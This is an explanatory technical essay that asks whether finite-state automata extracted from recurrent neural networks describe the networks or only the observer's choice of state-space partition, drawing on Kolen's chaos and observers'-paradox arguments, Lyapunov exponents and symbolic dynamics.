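# Are automata extracted from recurrent networks artifacts of how the observer divides the state space?

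## How an automaton is read off a recurrent network, and what would make it an artifact

Automaton extraction is a family of methods for describing a trained recurrent neural network as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Researchers took it up around 1990 with networks that had learned small artificial grammars, because a machine with four or ten states is far easier to understand than a table of real-valued weights. The network's internal state varies continuously, so the analyst has to decide which values count as the same state. In 1993 the computer scientist John Kolen argued that the resulting machines could depend more on that decision than on the network. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) records that Kolen called the practice "fool's gold".

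A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of activations at each step. In the notation of van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, lightly adapted:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

y(t) = g(h(t))

Here x(t) is the symbol at step t, h(t) is the hidden state (the vector of activations after that symbol), y(t) is the output, f is the recurrent map and g is the output map. The hidden state is the network's only memory of the string so far. The state space is the set of all values that h can take. In the early extraction work, each unit had an activation between 0 and 1, so the state space for N units was the N-dimensional cube [0,1]^N. The network accepted a string if the activation of a designated response unit was above 0.5 at the end of the string.

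A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has much the same structure. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, lists its five parts: a finite set of states, an input alphabet, a next-state function that gives one next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. A DFA with two states can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s by switching states on each 1 and staying in the same state on each 0. The next-state function corresponds to f and the accepting set to g. The remaining difference is that the automaton has only finitely many states.

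*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that a recurrent network on a real computer is itself a finite automaton. If it has D units and stores each activation in k bits, it has 2^(kD) states. For eight units at 32 bits each, that is 2^256, or about 10^77. Since a DFA that reproduces such a network exactly always exists, the useful questions are whether a small DFA can do so and whether its states correspond to anything inside the network.

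Cluster analysis gave the first reason to hope that an automaton could be read off a recurrent network. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. After 60,000 training strings, it classified 70,000 random strings, of which only 0.3 per cent were grammatical, as grammatical or ungrammatical without a mistake. The researchers then recorded hidden states and grouped them by similarity. The groups matched the nodes of the grammar, since hidden states that called for the same predictions were grouped together whichever letter the network had just read. The clusters alone do not specify an automaton because they leave out how the network moves from one cluster to the next, which extraction adds.

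### Cutting the state space into a grid

Giles, Miller and colleagues turned the clustering observation into a procedure in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991). Omlin and Giles described it in more detail in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). The key step is quantization, which divides the state space into finitely many cells.

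1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units this makes q^N cells.
2. Take the network's initial hidden state. Its cell becomes the start state of the automaton, with the label "accept" if the response unit is above 0.5 at that vector and "reject" otherwise.
3. From that vector, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn and note the cell in which the new vector lands. Record a transition to that cell. If the search has not met the cell before, it becomes a new state with its own label. If it has, follow that branch no further.
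4. Do the same for every new state, shortest strings first, always continuing from the vector that reached the cell first.
5. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol, and minimize the result.

Omlin and Giles used networks of eight units and values of q from 2 to 10, so the number of cells ranged from 256 to 100 million. The search stays feasible because it enters only the cells that the network reaches, and because it starts at q = 2 and raises q only until the automaton classifies every training string correctly.

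Most of the later problems come from the fourth step, which uses the first hidden state found in a cell to represent the continuum of states there. Jacobsson points out that two points in cell A may move, on the same symbol, to different cells B and C, so a deterministic network looks random at the level of cells. The search misses this because it follows only one of the two points. Kolen's argument from sensitive dynamics starts from this spread within a cell. A cell's label also depends on which point the search reaches first. At q = 3, the middle interval of the response unit runs from one third to two thirds and includes the threshold of 0.5, so any cell in that band can contain both accepting and rejecting points.

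*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) handles the conflict differently. It clusters hidden states instead of using a grid, keeps the most common transition from each cluster for each symbol, and splits clusters to resolve the remaining conflicts. The analyst again ends up with one next state where the data had several.

Omlin and Giles illustrate the grid procedure with a network of two units and q = 3. The state space is a unit square, which the grid divides into nine cells, numbered in order of first visit. The initial vector lies in cell 1, in the accepting region. A 1 keeps the network in cell 1 and a 0 takes it to cell 2. (The printed text swaps these two symbols, which would contradict the extracted machine.) From cell 2, a 0 leads to cell 3 and a 1 to cell 4. The moves from cells 3 and 4 add only cell 5, and those from cell 5 add cell 6. Cell 6 leads to no new cells,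 so the search ends without entering the other three. The six-state machine accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 000.

This language needs fewer than six states, and minimization removes the extra ones by merging states that accept exactly the same continuations. The usual algorithm starts with one block of accepting states and one of rejecting states, and splits a block whenever some symbol sends two of its members to different blocks. In the example, cells 1 to 4 accept and cells 5 and 6 reject. Cell 3, which the network reaches on 00, splits off first because one more 0 takes it to a rejecting cell. Cell 2 splits off next because a 0 takes it to cell 3. Cells 1 and 4 stay together because a 0 takes either of them to cell 2 and a 1 takes either of them to cell 1 or cell 4. Cells 5 and 6 also stay together because a string that already contains 000 is rejected whatever follows.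 The four remaining states are those of the automaton that Forcada gives for the same language.

| State | The string so far | Cells merged | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | is empty or ends in 1 | 1, 4 | B | A | accept |
| B | ends in exactly one 0 | 2 | C | A | accept |
| C | ends in exactly two 0s | 3 | D | A | accept |
| D | contains 000 | 5, 6 | D | D | reject |

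The smallest DFA for a language is unique, apart from the names of its states. So if one grid divides part of the square into three cells and another divides the same part into five, the resulting machines may look very different but still be the same after minimization. They compute different things only if their minimized versions differ.

### When two hidden states are one state

The criterion that merged cells 1 and 4 into one state does not depend on their positions in the square. For strings, this criterion is called the Nerode relation. Two strings x and y are equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation z, xz belongs to L exactly when yz does. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) presents the Myhill–Nerode theorem: some DFA accepts L exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the minimal DFA has one state for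 each class.

By the same definition, two hidden states are future-equivalent if the network gives the same outputs from both for every possible continuation of the input. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) uses the same idea for automata, under the name predictive equivalence. A state in this sense contains whatever information about past inputs still affects future outputs. The definition does not depend on the distance between activation vectors.

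In trained networks, states that are close together can function differently, and states that are far apart can function the same way. In 1988 Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings of at most eight letters from the same small grammar. After TSSXXV the next letter may be P or V. After TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, only V leads to a string within the limit. The activations in the two cases differed only slightly, but the network's output for P was 0.54 after the shorter sequence and 0.02 after the longer one. A cell large enough to contain both states would have merged them, even though the network treats them differently. The grammar also has one occurrence of V that always comes last in a string. The network predicted the end there with maximum certainty every time,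 but its hidden states at that point still fell into separate groups according to the path that led to them. A fine enough grid would count those groups as several states, and only minimization would merge them. Jacobsson concludes that a good quantization for extraction needs cells that are coherent in function, and that coherence in space matters less.

Training can make the distance between hidden states track future-equivalence more closely. Van Rossem and Saxe studied networks that learn the even-or-odd task described above, and they counted two strings as reaching the same state only when their hidden states coincided. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged during training agreed on all future outputs. However, hidden states for short strings may stay apart even when they have the same future, which leaves redundant states in the automaton.

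Future-equivalence is harder to test than distance because it is defined over infinitely many continuations. In a DFA with n states, continuations of fewer than n symbols can distinguish any two states that aren't equivalent, and continuations of logarithmic length suffice for the random automata in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*. For a network, n isn't known beforehand, so a finite set of continuations can prove that two hidden states differ but can only make it likely that they agree.

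### Three charges behind the word "artifact"

Calling an extracted automaton an artifact can mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not rule out the others.

The simplest sign of an artifact is that the machine changes when the cells change. Omlin and Giles extracted automata from a single trained network at q = 3, q = 6 and q = 8, and obtained three different machines after minimization, although all three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly. Giles and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with a randomly generated grammar whose minimal DFA has ten states. A network with six units yielded that ten-state machine at q = 2, 3 and 4. At other values of q, the minimized machines were all different, and most had more than 100 states. An analyst who tried only one of those other values would have had a large automaton and no indication that a slightly different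 grid would produce another. Dependence on the cells does not make every machine in such a series an artifact, since one grid may be too coarse and another may suit the network well. But a machine from a single quantization can't be attributed to the network itself until other quantizations have been tried.

A separate complaint is that the automaton misstates what the network outputs. Fidelity, which is how often the automaton and the network give the same answer, is easy to confuse with accuracy on the task. In the experiment with the ten-state grammar, the trained networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent, while the extracted ten-state automaton made no errors. Giles and colleagues rightly counted this as a success, because they wanted the grammar. As a description of the network, however, the automaton is wrong on exactly the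 strings that the network misclassifies. Jacobsson found in 2006 that no study had yet measured fidelity separately from accuracy, and that the two hardly differ when researchers extract only from networks that do their task well. Stability under a change of cells does not answer this complaint, because several grids can lead to the same grammar even when the network's answers depart from it on long strings.

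The machine can also get the network's outputs right even if its states play no part in producing them. No amount of agreement on outputs can rule this out. Jacobsson describes a method by Vahed and Omlin that builds a DFA from a record of input strings and the network's answers, without looking at the hidden states. If that method finds the minimal DFA of the network's language, the result is the same one that a perfect reading of the hidden states would give.

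In Van Rossem and Saxe's experiment, for example, the automaton inside the network is a complete tree before the hidden states merge, with a separate state for each training string. The training set contained all strings up to length 10, so the tree has about two thousand states. The two-state automaton for odd and even would match this network on practically every training string, but would poorly describe how the network arrives at its answers. Cleeremans and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 1989. A network with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same acceptance tests, but its hidden states no longer lined up clearly with the nodes of the grammar and tended to preserve details of the path. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) reports an intermediate case, in which a linear function of the hidden state recovers small groups of the minimal DFA's states very well,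 but not the individual states.

This last charge needs careful wording, because an observer can always tag each hidden state with the automaton state that its string reaches. If the automaton is faithful, the tags will predict the outputs, but so far they are only the observer's labels. For the states to belong to the network, the hidden states under one tag must share a feature that the recurrent map uses, and changing that feature must alter the later outputs as the automaton predicts. Establishing this requires an experiment that changes the hidden state while the network is running, since no number of recordings is enough.

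## The first objection: sensitive dynamics split every cell

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, started from future-equivalence, the criterion that minimization relies on, and objected that extraction methods ignore it when they group hidden states by position. Set out in steps, the argument from sensitive dynamics is this:

1. A cell can serve as a state of an automaton only if all the hidden states in it are future-equivalent.
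2. Some recurrent networks are sensitive to initial conditions. Hidden states that start close together separate exponentially, yet remain on a bounded set called the attractor, where the network's activity settles.
3. In such a network any cell on the attractor, however small, contains hidden states that later land in different cells and give different outputs, even if the inputs are the same.
4. No cell is therefore a state, and a machine that gives each cell a single next cell does not describe the network.

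Jacobsson remarked that two points in one cell may move to different cells, though a finer grid might separate those two points. Kolen made the stronger claim that in a sensitive network no grid is fine enough to prevent such splits. Kolen also thought it very difficult, probably intractable, to tell a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

The demonstration used a network of three recurrent units without input. At each step every unit takes the hyperbolic tangent of a weighted sum, which keeps its activation between −1 and 1. The output is A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. After one step all of them gave B, and the ball had stretched in one direction. At iteration 7 the points lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A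 and others B. By iteration 10 all of them were back on the A side, but they no longer resembled a ball. At iteration 17 they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet and gave both outputs, and by iteration 50 they covered the attractor.

An extraction program that treated the ball as one cell would have followed a single point. Its predictions would have been right for all 1,000 points up to iteration 6, and after that only for the points that happened to agree with the one it followed.

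### Why finer cells only buy time

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast nearby hidden states separate. Two states that start a small distance δ apart are about δe^(λk) apart after k steps. A network with N units has N exponents, one for each independent direction, and the largest determines whether small cells spread. According to *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), a positive largest exponent indicates chaos, a negative one means that nearby trajectories converge, and one near zero means that small differences neither grow nor decay quickly.

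To calculate λ, one follows an infinitesimal difference along a trajectory. Let J(t) be the matrix of derivatives of h(t) with respect to h(t−1). *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the exponent over K steps as

λ_K = (1/K) ln σ_max( J(K) ⋯ J(1) )

where σ_max is the largest factor by which the product of the matrices stretches any direction. The exponent in the strict sense is the limit for large K.

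Now take a cell of width ε, measured in units of the attractor's size. After k steps its contents span about εe^(λk), and they cover the attractor when this reaches 1. The cell therefore lasts for about

k = ln(1/ε) / λ

steps. With λ = 0.693, a cell one thousandth as wide as the attractor lasts about 10 steps, and a cell one millionth as wide lasts about 20. Making the cells a thousand times narrower has gained ten steps. The first wrong output can come well before the end of this period if a boundary lies in the way, as it did at iteration 7 in Kolen's run.

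Kolen did not report λ, but the cloud grew about a hundredfold in at most 50 steps, so λ was at least about ln(100)/50, or 0.09. A ball a thousand times smaller would have taken at most about 75 more steps to grow to the same size.

The formula also distinguishes Kolen's problem from a badly placed grid. A finer grid permanently fixes a cell that splits because it straddles two groups of hidden states that the network keeps separate. But when a cell splits because λ is positive, making the cells ten times narrower only delays the split by ln(10)/λ steps.

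### One map under three partitions

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, is simple enough to work out exactly how different partitions affect the description of a chaotic system. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Each step doubles small distances, so λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Kolen used this map, cut at one third and two thirds, as an example of a deterministic rule whose sequence of cells looks random.

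Because the map has no input, the machine here describes which sequences of cell labels can occur. The Nerode relation again determines which histories share a state. The machine's entropy is the rate at which the number of possible sequences grows with their length. It equals the limit of ln M(n)/n as n goes to infinity, where M(n) is the number of possible sequences of length n.

We can cut the interval at 1/2 and label the lower half A and the upper half B. Doubling stretches each half over the whole interval, so either label can follow any history. An automaton for these label sequences therefore needs only one state, with a transition to itself for each label. There are 2^n sequences of length n, so the entropy is ln 2.

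Cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 divide the interval into thirds A, B and C, from the bottom up. Doubling maps A onto A and B, B onto C and A, and C onto B and C. Each third has a different pair of successors, so the machine needs three states. Every state still has two successors, so the number of possible sequences doubles with each step and the entropy is again ln 2.

Finally, if we keep only the cut at 1/3, A is the lowest third and B is everything above it. Doubling a point in the lowest third gives a number below 2/3, so if the labels are A, B, B, the first B must be in the middle third. Doubling the middle third leads to one of the outer thirds, so the second B must be in the top third. Doubling the top third always gives a number above 1/3, so the next label must be B and the word ABBA can never occur.

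Every sequence without ABBA occurs. The machine has to distinguish four situations: the last label was A, the last labels were AB, the last labels were ABB, or none of these. With each step, the number of sequences grows by a factor of 1.867, the largest root of z⁴ − 2z³ + z − 1 = 0, so the entropy is 0.624. If the single cut moves to 1/4, ABA can't occur and the machine needs only three states.

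| Cuts | States | Shortest words that cannot occur | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | none | 0.693 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 | AC, BB, CA | 0.693 |
| 1/3 | 4 | ABBA | 0.624 |
| 1/4 | 3 | ABA | 0.562 |

All four machines are already minimal, so minimization cannot reconcile them. To that extent Kolen was right that the cutting affects the machine.

The absence of ABBA also shows that a missing sequence may not reflect a rule of the system. ChaosBook's *Charting the State Space* explains that in most dynamical systems some label sequences never occur, and it calls these restrictions pruning rules. In the doubling map, the cut at 1/2 allows every sequence, so ABBA is missing only because of the cut at 1/3.

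### Partitions that lose information and partitions that do not

The difference in entropy reflects a loss of information. Under the doubling map, the points 11/63 and 15/63 each return to their starting values after six steps. With a single cut at 1/3, both produce ABBBBB repeatedly, so they can't be told apart from their labels, however long the record. With the cut at 1/2, they produce AABABB and AABBBB, which differ at the fourth label. The cuts at thirds produce ABCBCB and ABCCCB, which also differ at the fourth label.

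A generating partition avoids this confusion. *Causation Entropy from Symbolic Representations of Dynamical Systems* (Cafaro, Lord and colleagues, 2015) defines it as one in which every symbol sequence corresponds to a unique trajectory. The cut at 1/2 meets this condition, apart from some ambiguity at the boundaries, because its labels are the binary digits of x. *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions* (Adler, 1996) likewise presents symbolic dynamics as a generalization of decimal expansion, and points out that a useful symbolism requires a partition with special properties.

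In a Markov partition, only the current cell matters for the next one. Cutting the doubling map at 1/2 or at thirds gives a Markov partition because the image of each cell is made up of whole cells. The single cut at 1/3 does not, because doubling A gives the interval from 0 to 2/3, which ends in the middle of B. Cafaro and colleagues note that a generating partition need not be Markov. Two Markov partitions of the same map can also give different machines, since the cut at 1/2 gives a machine with one state and the cuts at thirds give a machine with three.

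The Markov property can fail even when the machine is small. Suppose the starting point is random. With the single cut at 1/3, the chance that the next label is A depends on how many Bs have followed the last A. After three, four, five and six Bs it is 1/4, 1/6, 1/5 and 3/16, and it changes again with every further B. Four states are enough to list the sequences that can occur, but no finite number of states gives the exact probabilities. With the cut at 1/2, one state is enough to list the sequences and give their exact probabilities.

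Cafaro and colleagues examined this dependence in the tent map, a relative of the doubling map that folds the upper half back instead of dropping the integer part. They measured the Markov order, which is the number of past labels that matter for the next one. The order depended sensitively on the partition and did not necessarily approach the original system's value as the cells became finer. So an analyst can't assume that a finer grid gives an automaton closer to the network's dynamics.

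Bollt and colleagues studied the same danger in laboratory data in *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?* (2001). Experimenters often turn a chaotic signal into symbols by noting whether it is above or below an arbitrary threshold, and assume the symbols describe the original system. If the threshold is misplaced, the symbols can severely misrepresent that system. As the threshold moves away from its proper place, the measured entropy changes in steps and sometimes rises again, so a larger displacement can reduce it less than a smaller one. This supports half of Kolen's case, namely that an arbitrary partition can produce a machine that misdescribes the system. But calling a partition misplaced assumes that a better one exists.

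Finding that place is hard for anything like a network. Li and Lan (2026) report in *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* that the existence of generating partitions has been proved rigorously only for hyperbolic systems, in which every direction consistently stretches or contracts. For other systems, and for high-dimensional ones, whether such partitions exist and how to construct them remain open problems.

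We can at least check a candidate partition. If it is generating and the system has one positive Lyapunov exponent, the entropy of its label sequence, weighted by how often each sequence occurs, should converge to that exponent. Chai and Lan (2021), in *Symbolic partition in chaotic maps*, applied this test to the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system, at settings for which earlier researchers had proposed conflicting partitions. The entropy of their partition converged to the Lyapunov exponent, 0.26315. But they needed a trajectory of about two billion points for a system with two variables, and a network may have hundreds of variables.

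Even a generating partition does not turn cells into states in Kolen's sense. With the cut at 1/2, the complete sequence of labels identifies the starting point, but the current label does not help predict the next one. The one-state machine correctly describes every label sequence the map can produce, but it cannot predict which sequence will follow from a particular x. It is therefore no use to someone who wants a DFA that predicts a network's outputs from its current state.

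### What the argument leaves open

Kolen's third step holds for small cells, but a large cell with well-placed edges can avoid splitting even on a chaotic attractor. For example, in the map x → 3.6x(1−x), typical trajectories end up alternating between two separate intervals, from about 0.32 to 0.60 and from about 0.79 to 0.90. Nearby points within each interval still separate exponentially, so small cells split as Kolen predicted. But neither interval ever splits, so a cut at 0.7 gives a machine with two alternating states that is right at every step. Kolen's paper includes the same map with 3.68 in place of 3.6, where the two intervals have just merged and no such cut is available.

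Whether each interval counts as one state depends on the output. If the output only indicates which interval x is in, all points in an interval are future-equivalent, and the chaos inside makes no difference. If the output changes at 0.5, in the middle of the lower interval, points that start together eventually give different outputs. In a trained network, the output map g, which is part of the network, determines which case applies. A positive λ is therefore a reason to doubt small cells, but it doesn't prove that the network's outputs need infinitely many states, because the growing differences may never reach the output.

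Kolen's network also differs from those that people extract automata from. It read no input, and Kolen specified its weights without training it on a language. In an input-driven network each symbol applies its own map to the hidden state, and a symbol that contracts the state space can undo the stretching of earlier ones. Training can favour such contraction. The merging of hidden states that van Rossem and Saxe observed is the opposite of a spreading cloud. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, regard it as well established that a recurrent network can reliably represent the states of a DFA as regions of its state space. (Casey's theorem, which comes up later, gives the conditions under which noise forces such regions to exist.)

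The demonstration shows that extraction fails for some recurrent networks even with small cells, and a split cell discredits the partition it belongs to. Neither shows that every partition of every network is equally arbitrary. The objection's practical importance depends on how often training produces sensitive networks.

### How often trained networks are chaotic

*KPFlow* (2025) describes earlier work on networks with random recurrent weights, which settle to fixed points when the weights are small and become chaotic when they are large enough. Input tends to make recurrent networks less chaotic. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), driving the units of an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains) with independent random noise reduced the chaos.

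Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, found both chaotic and contracting behaviour in one trained network. They trained an LSTM with 228 hidden units to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then set all inputs to zero and started two copies from hidden states that differed by at most 10⁻⁷ in each component. The copies agreed at first, then diverged strongly and never settled into a repeating pattern. When the same network read real text, two copies that started far apart drew together after about 70 words. The evidence is thin, covering one component of the hidden state in a few runs of one network, but it addresses Kolen's argument directly because extraction always feeds the network input, the condition under which these copies converged.

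They also showed that prediction of this kind doesn't require chaos. They built a simpler gated network and proved that its activity always decays to zero without input. With about 5 million parameters each, this network reached a perplexity of 106.3 on the Penn Treebank and an LSTM reached 105.1. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, ran a larger search for chaos and found none. They trained an LSTM and a plain recurrent network on *Anna Karenina*, and let each generate text by feeding back its own most probable word. In about 15,000 runs per setting, from before training to epoch 40, every output sequence eventually repeated. Without input, every run ended at a fixed point, whereas Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM did not. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou reproduced the chaos that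 earlier work had reported for particular weights, but concluded that neither random initialization nor ordinary training leads to such weights.

They searched for repetition in the output words and did not measure λ, so their result doesn't rule out sensitivity while a run is still settling. The absence of chaos makes a finite automaton possible, but it may still be large. The trained LSTM's loops averaged 4,018 words at epoch 40, and a machine needs 4,018 states to reproduce a loop of that length, unless the loop is itself a shorter sequence repeated.

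In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020), Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues measured the exponents directly on real input. Their method tracks a set of perpendicular directions. At each step it applies J(t), records how much each direction stretches, and makes the directions perpendicular again. Each exponent is the average logarithm of the stretching in one direction. They trained 60 LSTMs with different settings to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, and measured each over 100 characters with 10 input sequences. The largest exponents were negative, and the networks that predicted best had values closest to zero.

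This makes sense for a task that needs memory, because small traces of earlier input disappear quickly when the exponent is strongly negative and last when it is near zero. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) likewise cites evidence that pushing the exponents towards zero during training helps recurrent networks learn long-time dependencies. The drawback for extraction is that differences between histories fade slowly, so although small cells do not spread out exponentially, a fine grid may record many cells for what is functionally one state.

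The exponent also describes only differences between hidden states that start close together. A network that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even must keep its hidden states for odd and even in two separate groups indefinitely, however strongly it contracts around each group. Its λ can still be negative, because λ doesn't measure the distance between the groups.

Trained networks are usually stable, but some tasks require chaos. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) trained networks on a temperature record from Jena, Germany. With trends and yearly cycles removed, the record has a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.017. A network that reproduces the dynamics of such a record must also be sensitive, so Kolen's objection fully applies to it.

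*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a largest exponent of 0.196 ± 0.016 for a trained model of ordinary language, which the paper calls mildly chaotic. The model has 96 million parameters and applies self-attention repeatedly. At that rate, a cell one thousandth as wide as the attractor would stretch to the attractor's full width in about 35 steps. Each step updates the model's internal state rather than reading a new symbol of a string, so the result does not carry over directly to the networks in extraction studies. It does show that a trained model can have a positive exponent and still do its task respectably, since its validation loss was 5.67, compared with 5.58 for a larger GPT-2 model trained on the same text.

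The most recent work suggests that chaos depends on how a trained model is run as well as on its weights. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) feeds a language model's average prediction back to it as its next input. Raising the temperature setting evens out the probabilities of the next words, and when it is high enough, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that every starting point leads to the same final state. At other settings the same kind of loop is chaotic. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the exponent as still unmeasured for ordinary text generation, in which the model receives one chosen word at a time.

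Anyone using an extracted automaton should therefore measure λ on the network it came from, with strings of the kind the automaton is meant to cover. An exponent measured with zero input can have the wrong sign, as it does for the LSTM of Laurent and von Brecht. The calculation took Vogt and colleagues only about 4 per cent as long as training the network. If λ is clearly negative, small cells do not spread and Kolen's third step fails for that network. If λ is positive, the next question is whether the growing differences ever change the output.

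## The second objection: a different measurement gives a different kind of machine

Kolen's second objection applies even to systems that are not chaotic, such as a turning wheel, and it concerns the kind of machine an observer finds as well as the number of states. Kolen and Pollack (1993) called it the observers' paradox in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* and developed it further in a 1995 article of that name. Pollack had studied recurrent networks with finite descriptions and infinitely many states, and they had originally hoped to match the dynamics of such networks to the standard classes of formal languages. After many failed attempts, they blamed the assumption that a physical system has a computational complexity of its own.

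They separated two meanings of complexity. The first, which they called complexion, is the number of states or moving parts. An observer can easily change it by looking more closely. A rock seen as a whole never changes state, but at the scale of atoms it passes through a great many states. The second is the complexity class, the kind of machinery a description needs, however many parts it has. Three classes matter here, and each contains the one before it.

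- A language is regular if some DFA accepts it.
- A language is context-free if a machine with finitely many states and a stack can accept it. A stack is an unlimited memory that gives access only to the item stored last.
- A language is context-sensitive if a machine can accept it by moving back and forth over the string and rewriting it, without needing more space than the string takes up.

Here rⁿ means n r's in a row. The strings rⁿlⁿ, for every n, form a context-free language that is not regular, because a machine that recognizes them has to store n, however large it is. A stack can do this by storing one item for each r and removing one for each l. A single stack is not enough for the strings rⁿcⁿlⁿ, because checking the c's against the r's empties it and leaves nothing to check the l's against.

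### Sampling a wheel

An observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. A line through the centre divides the dot's path into a right half and a left half. At fixed intervals the observer writes down r or l for the half that contains the dot. A run of r's followed by a run of l's makes one "sentence", which covers one turn.

If the observer takes 7.3 samples per turn, each half turn lasts 3.65 sampling intervals, so every run has three or four symbols. A full turn contains seven or eight samples, so its two runs can't both have three symbols. The only possible sentences are rrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrrllll.

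The sentence depends on u, the time in sampling intervals between the dot entering the right half and the first sample there. If u is below 0.30, the sentence is rrrrllll; between 0.30 and 0.65, it is rrrrlll; above that, it is rrrllll. With each turn, u drops by 0.3, wrapping around to stay between 0 and 1. The record repeats exactly every ten turns, or 73 samples.

At other speeds the runs have other lengths, but the two runs in a sentence never differ by more than one. Kolen and Pollack pooled the sentences of a large population of wheels turning at different speeds, much as one might infer English from many individual speakers. The pooled language contains rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n from 1 upwards. Four rules generate it:

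S → rSl, S → rl, S → rrl, S → rll

The grammar is context-free because each rule replaces S regardless of the symbols next to it. No DFA accepts the language, because it has infinitely many Nerode classes. A run of n+1 r's may be followed by n+2 l's, but a run of n r's may not, so each run length is in its own class.

If the observer divides the circle into three regions and writes r, c or l, the sentences have the form rⁿcᵐlᵏ, where no two of n, m and k differ by more than one. The pooled language is now context-sensitive but no longer context-free, although the wheels have not changed.

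Kolen and Pollack traced the balance between r's and l's to the observer. The dot sweeps equal angles in equal times, so an observer who cuts the circle into equal halves is bound to get runs of nearly equal length. They rejected the possible reply that the wheel's speed and angle together serve as a stack, because a real stack lets a machine add and remove symbols at will. They also pointed out that the way an observer splits the record into sentences can change the class of the language. If a sentence has three runs instead of two, even the two-region record gives a context-sensitive language.

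A population of wheels is not a single physical system, so Kolen and Pollack built a version with one wheel. A chaotic map, x → 4x(1−x), supplies noise, and further variables smooth it into slow changes of speed. They plotted the length of each run of r's against the length of the run of l's, and the points lay along a diagonal. According to the pumping lemma, every long enough string in a regular language contains a piece that can be repeated any number of times without leaving the language. Here such repetition would produce horizontal or vertical lines, so they took the diagonal as a sign of a context-free language. With three regions they found a diagonal in three dimensions, which they took as a sign of a context-sensitive language. They concluded that computational complexity arises from a physical system's dynamics together with an observer's measurements, and is not intrinsic to the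 system.

### Where the higher class comes from

A single wheel at a fixed speed produces only a few sentences. With two regions it produces at most three. With three equal regions and 7.3 samples per turn it produces four: rrrcclll, rrrccll, rrcccll and rrcclll. Every finite set of strings is regular, since a DFA can have a separate path for each string. The minimal DFA for the three two-region sentences has 13 states, including one for strings that can no longer become valid sentences. Going from two regions to three changes the machine, but it still has finitely many states.

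The higher classes appear only when the observer pools different speeds or the speed varies, and only if the runs can be arbitrarily long. If the slowest wheel gives 1,000 samples per turn, no run is longer than about 500 symbols, and the pooled language is finite.

| Source of the sentences | Two regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|
| One wheel, fixed speed | regular | regular |
| Many speeds, with a lower limit | regular | regular |
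| Many speeds, arbitrarily slow | context-free | context-sensitive |

The classes in the table are the lowest that fit. The single-wheel version with chaotic speed has the same weakness. Its plotted runs reach several hundred symbols, and a DFA can reproduce any such finite plot with a number of states roughly proportional to the longest run. The diagonal is a good reason to prefer a four-rule grammar to an automaton with many hundreds of states, but it does not rule out the automaton.

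The table describes sets of sentences, as Kolen and Pollack did, and ignores their order. If the number of samples per turn is irrational, the full record of even one wheel never repeats, so no finite machine without input can reproduce it. But this holds with both two regions and three, so it doesn't support the claim that the number of regions determines the class.

The paradox remains only in the bottom row, where the range of speeds is unlimited and the complexity class does depend on the number of regions. A claim about the complexity class of an extracted automaton therefore needs a stated set of outputs and range of conditions.

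### What changes when the wheel reads input

Kolen applied the paradox directly to extraction and concluded that the researcher's bias is what makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton. But the wheel takes no input, and the regions on it define the symbols of its language. When a recurrent network is trained to accept or reject strings, the task fixes its input alphabet and output threshold before anyone divides its state space, and these determine which strings it accepts.

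We can make the wheel itself into such a system. Suppose each 1 in the input rotates the wheel by 1/7.3 of a turn, each 0 leaves it still, and the system accepts the string if the dot ends up in the right half. The angle is the hidden state, and it takes 73 different values. The answer depends only on the number of 1s modulo 73, and the minimal DFA has 73 states.

An analyst can cut this circle into any number of cells. Two or three cells give too few states, and the resulting machine makes mistakes that show up when its outputs are compared with the wheel's. A thousand equal cells put each of the 73 angles in its own cell, and extraction then recovers the right machine. The choice of cells affects whether the analyst finds the DFA, but not whether the language is regular. Moving the boundary between accepting and rejecting does change the language, because that boundary is part of the system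 under study.

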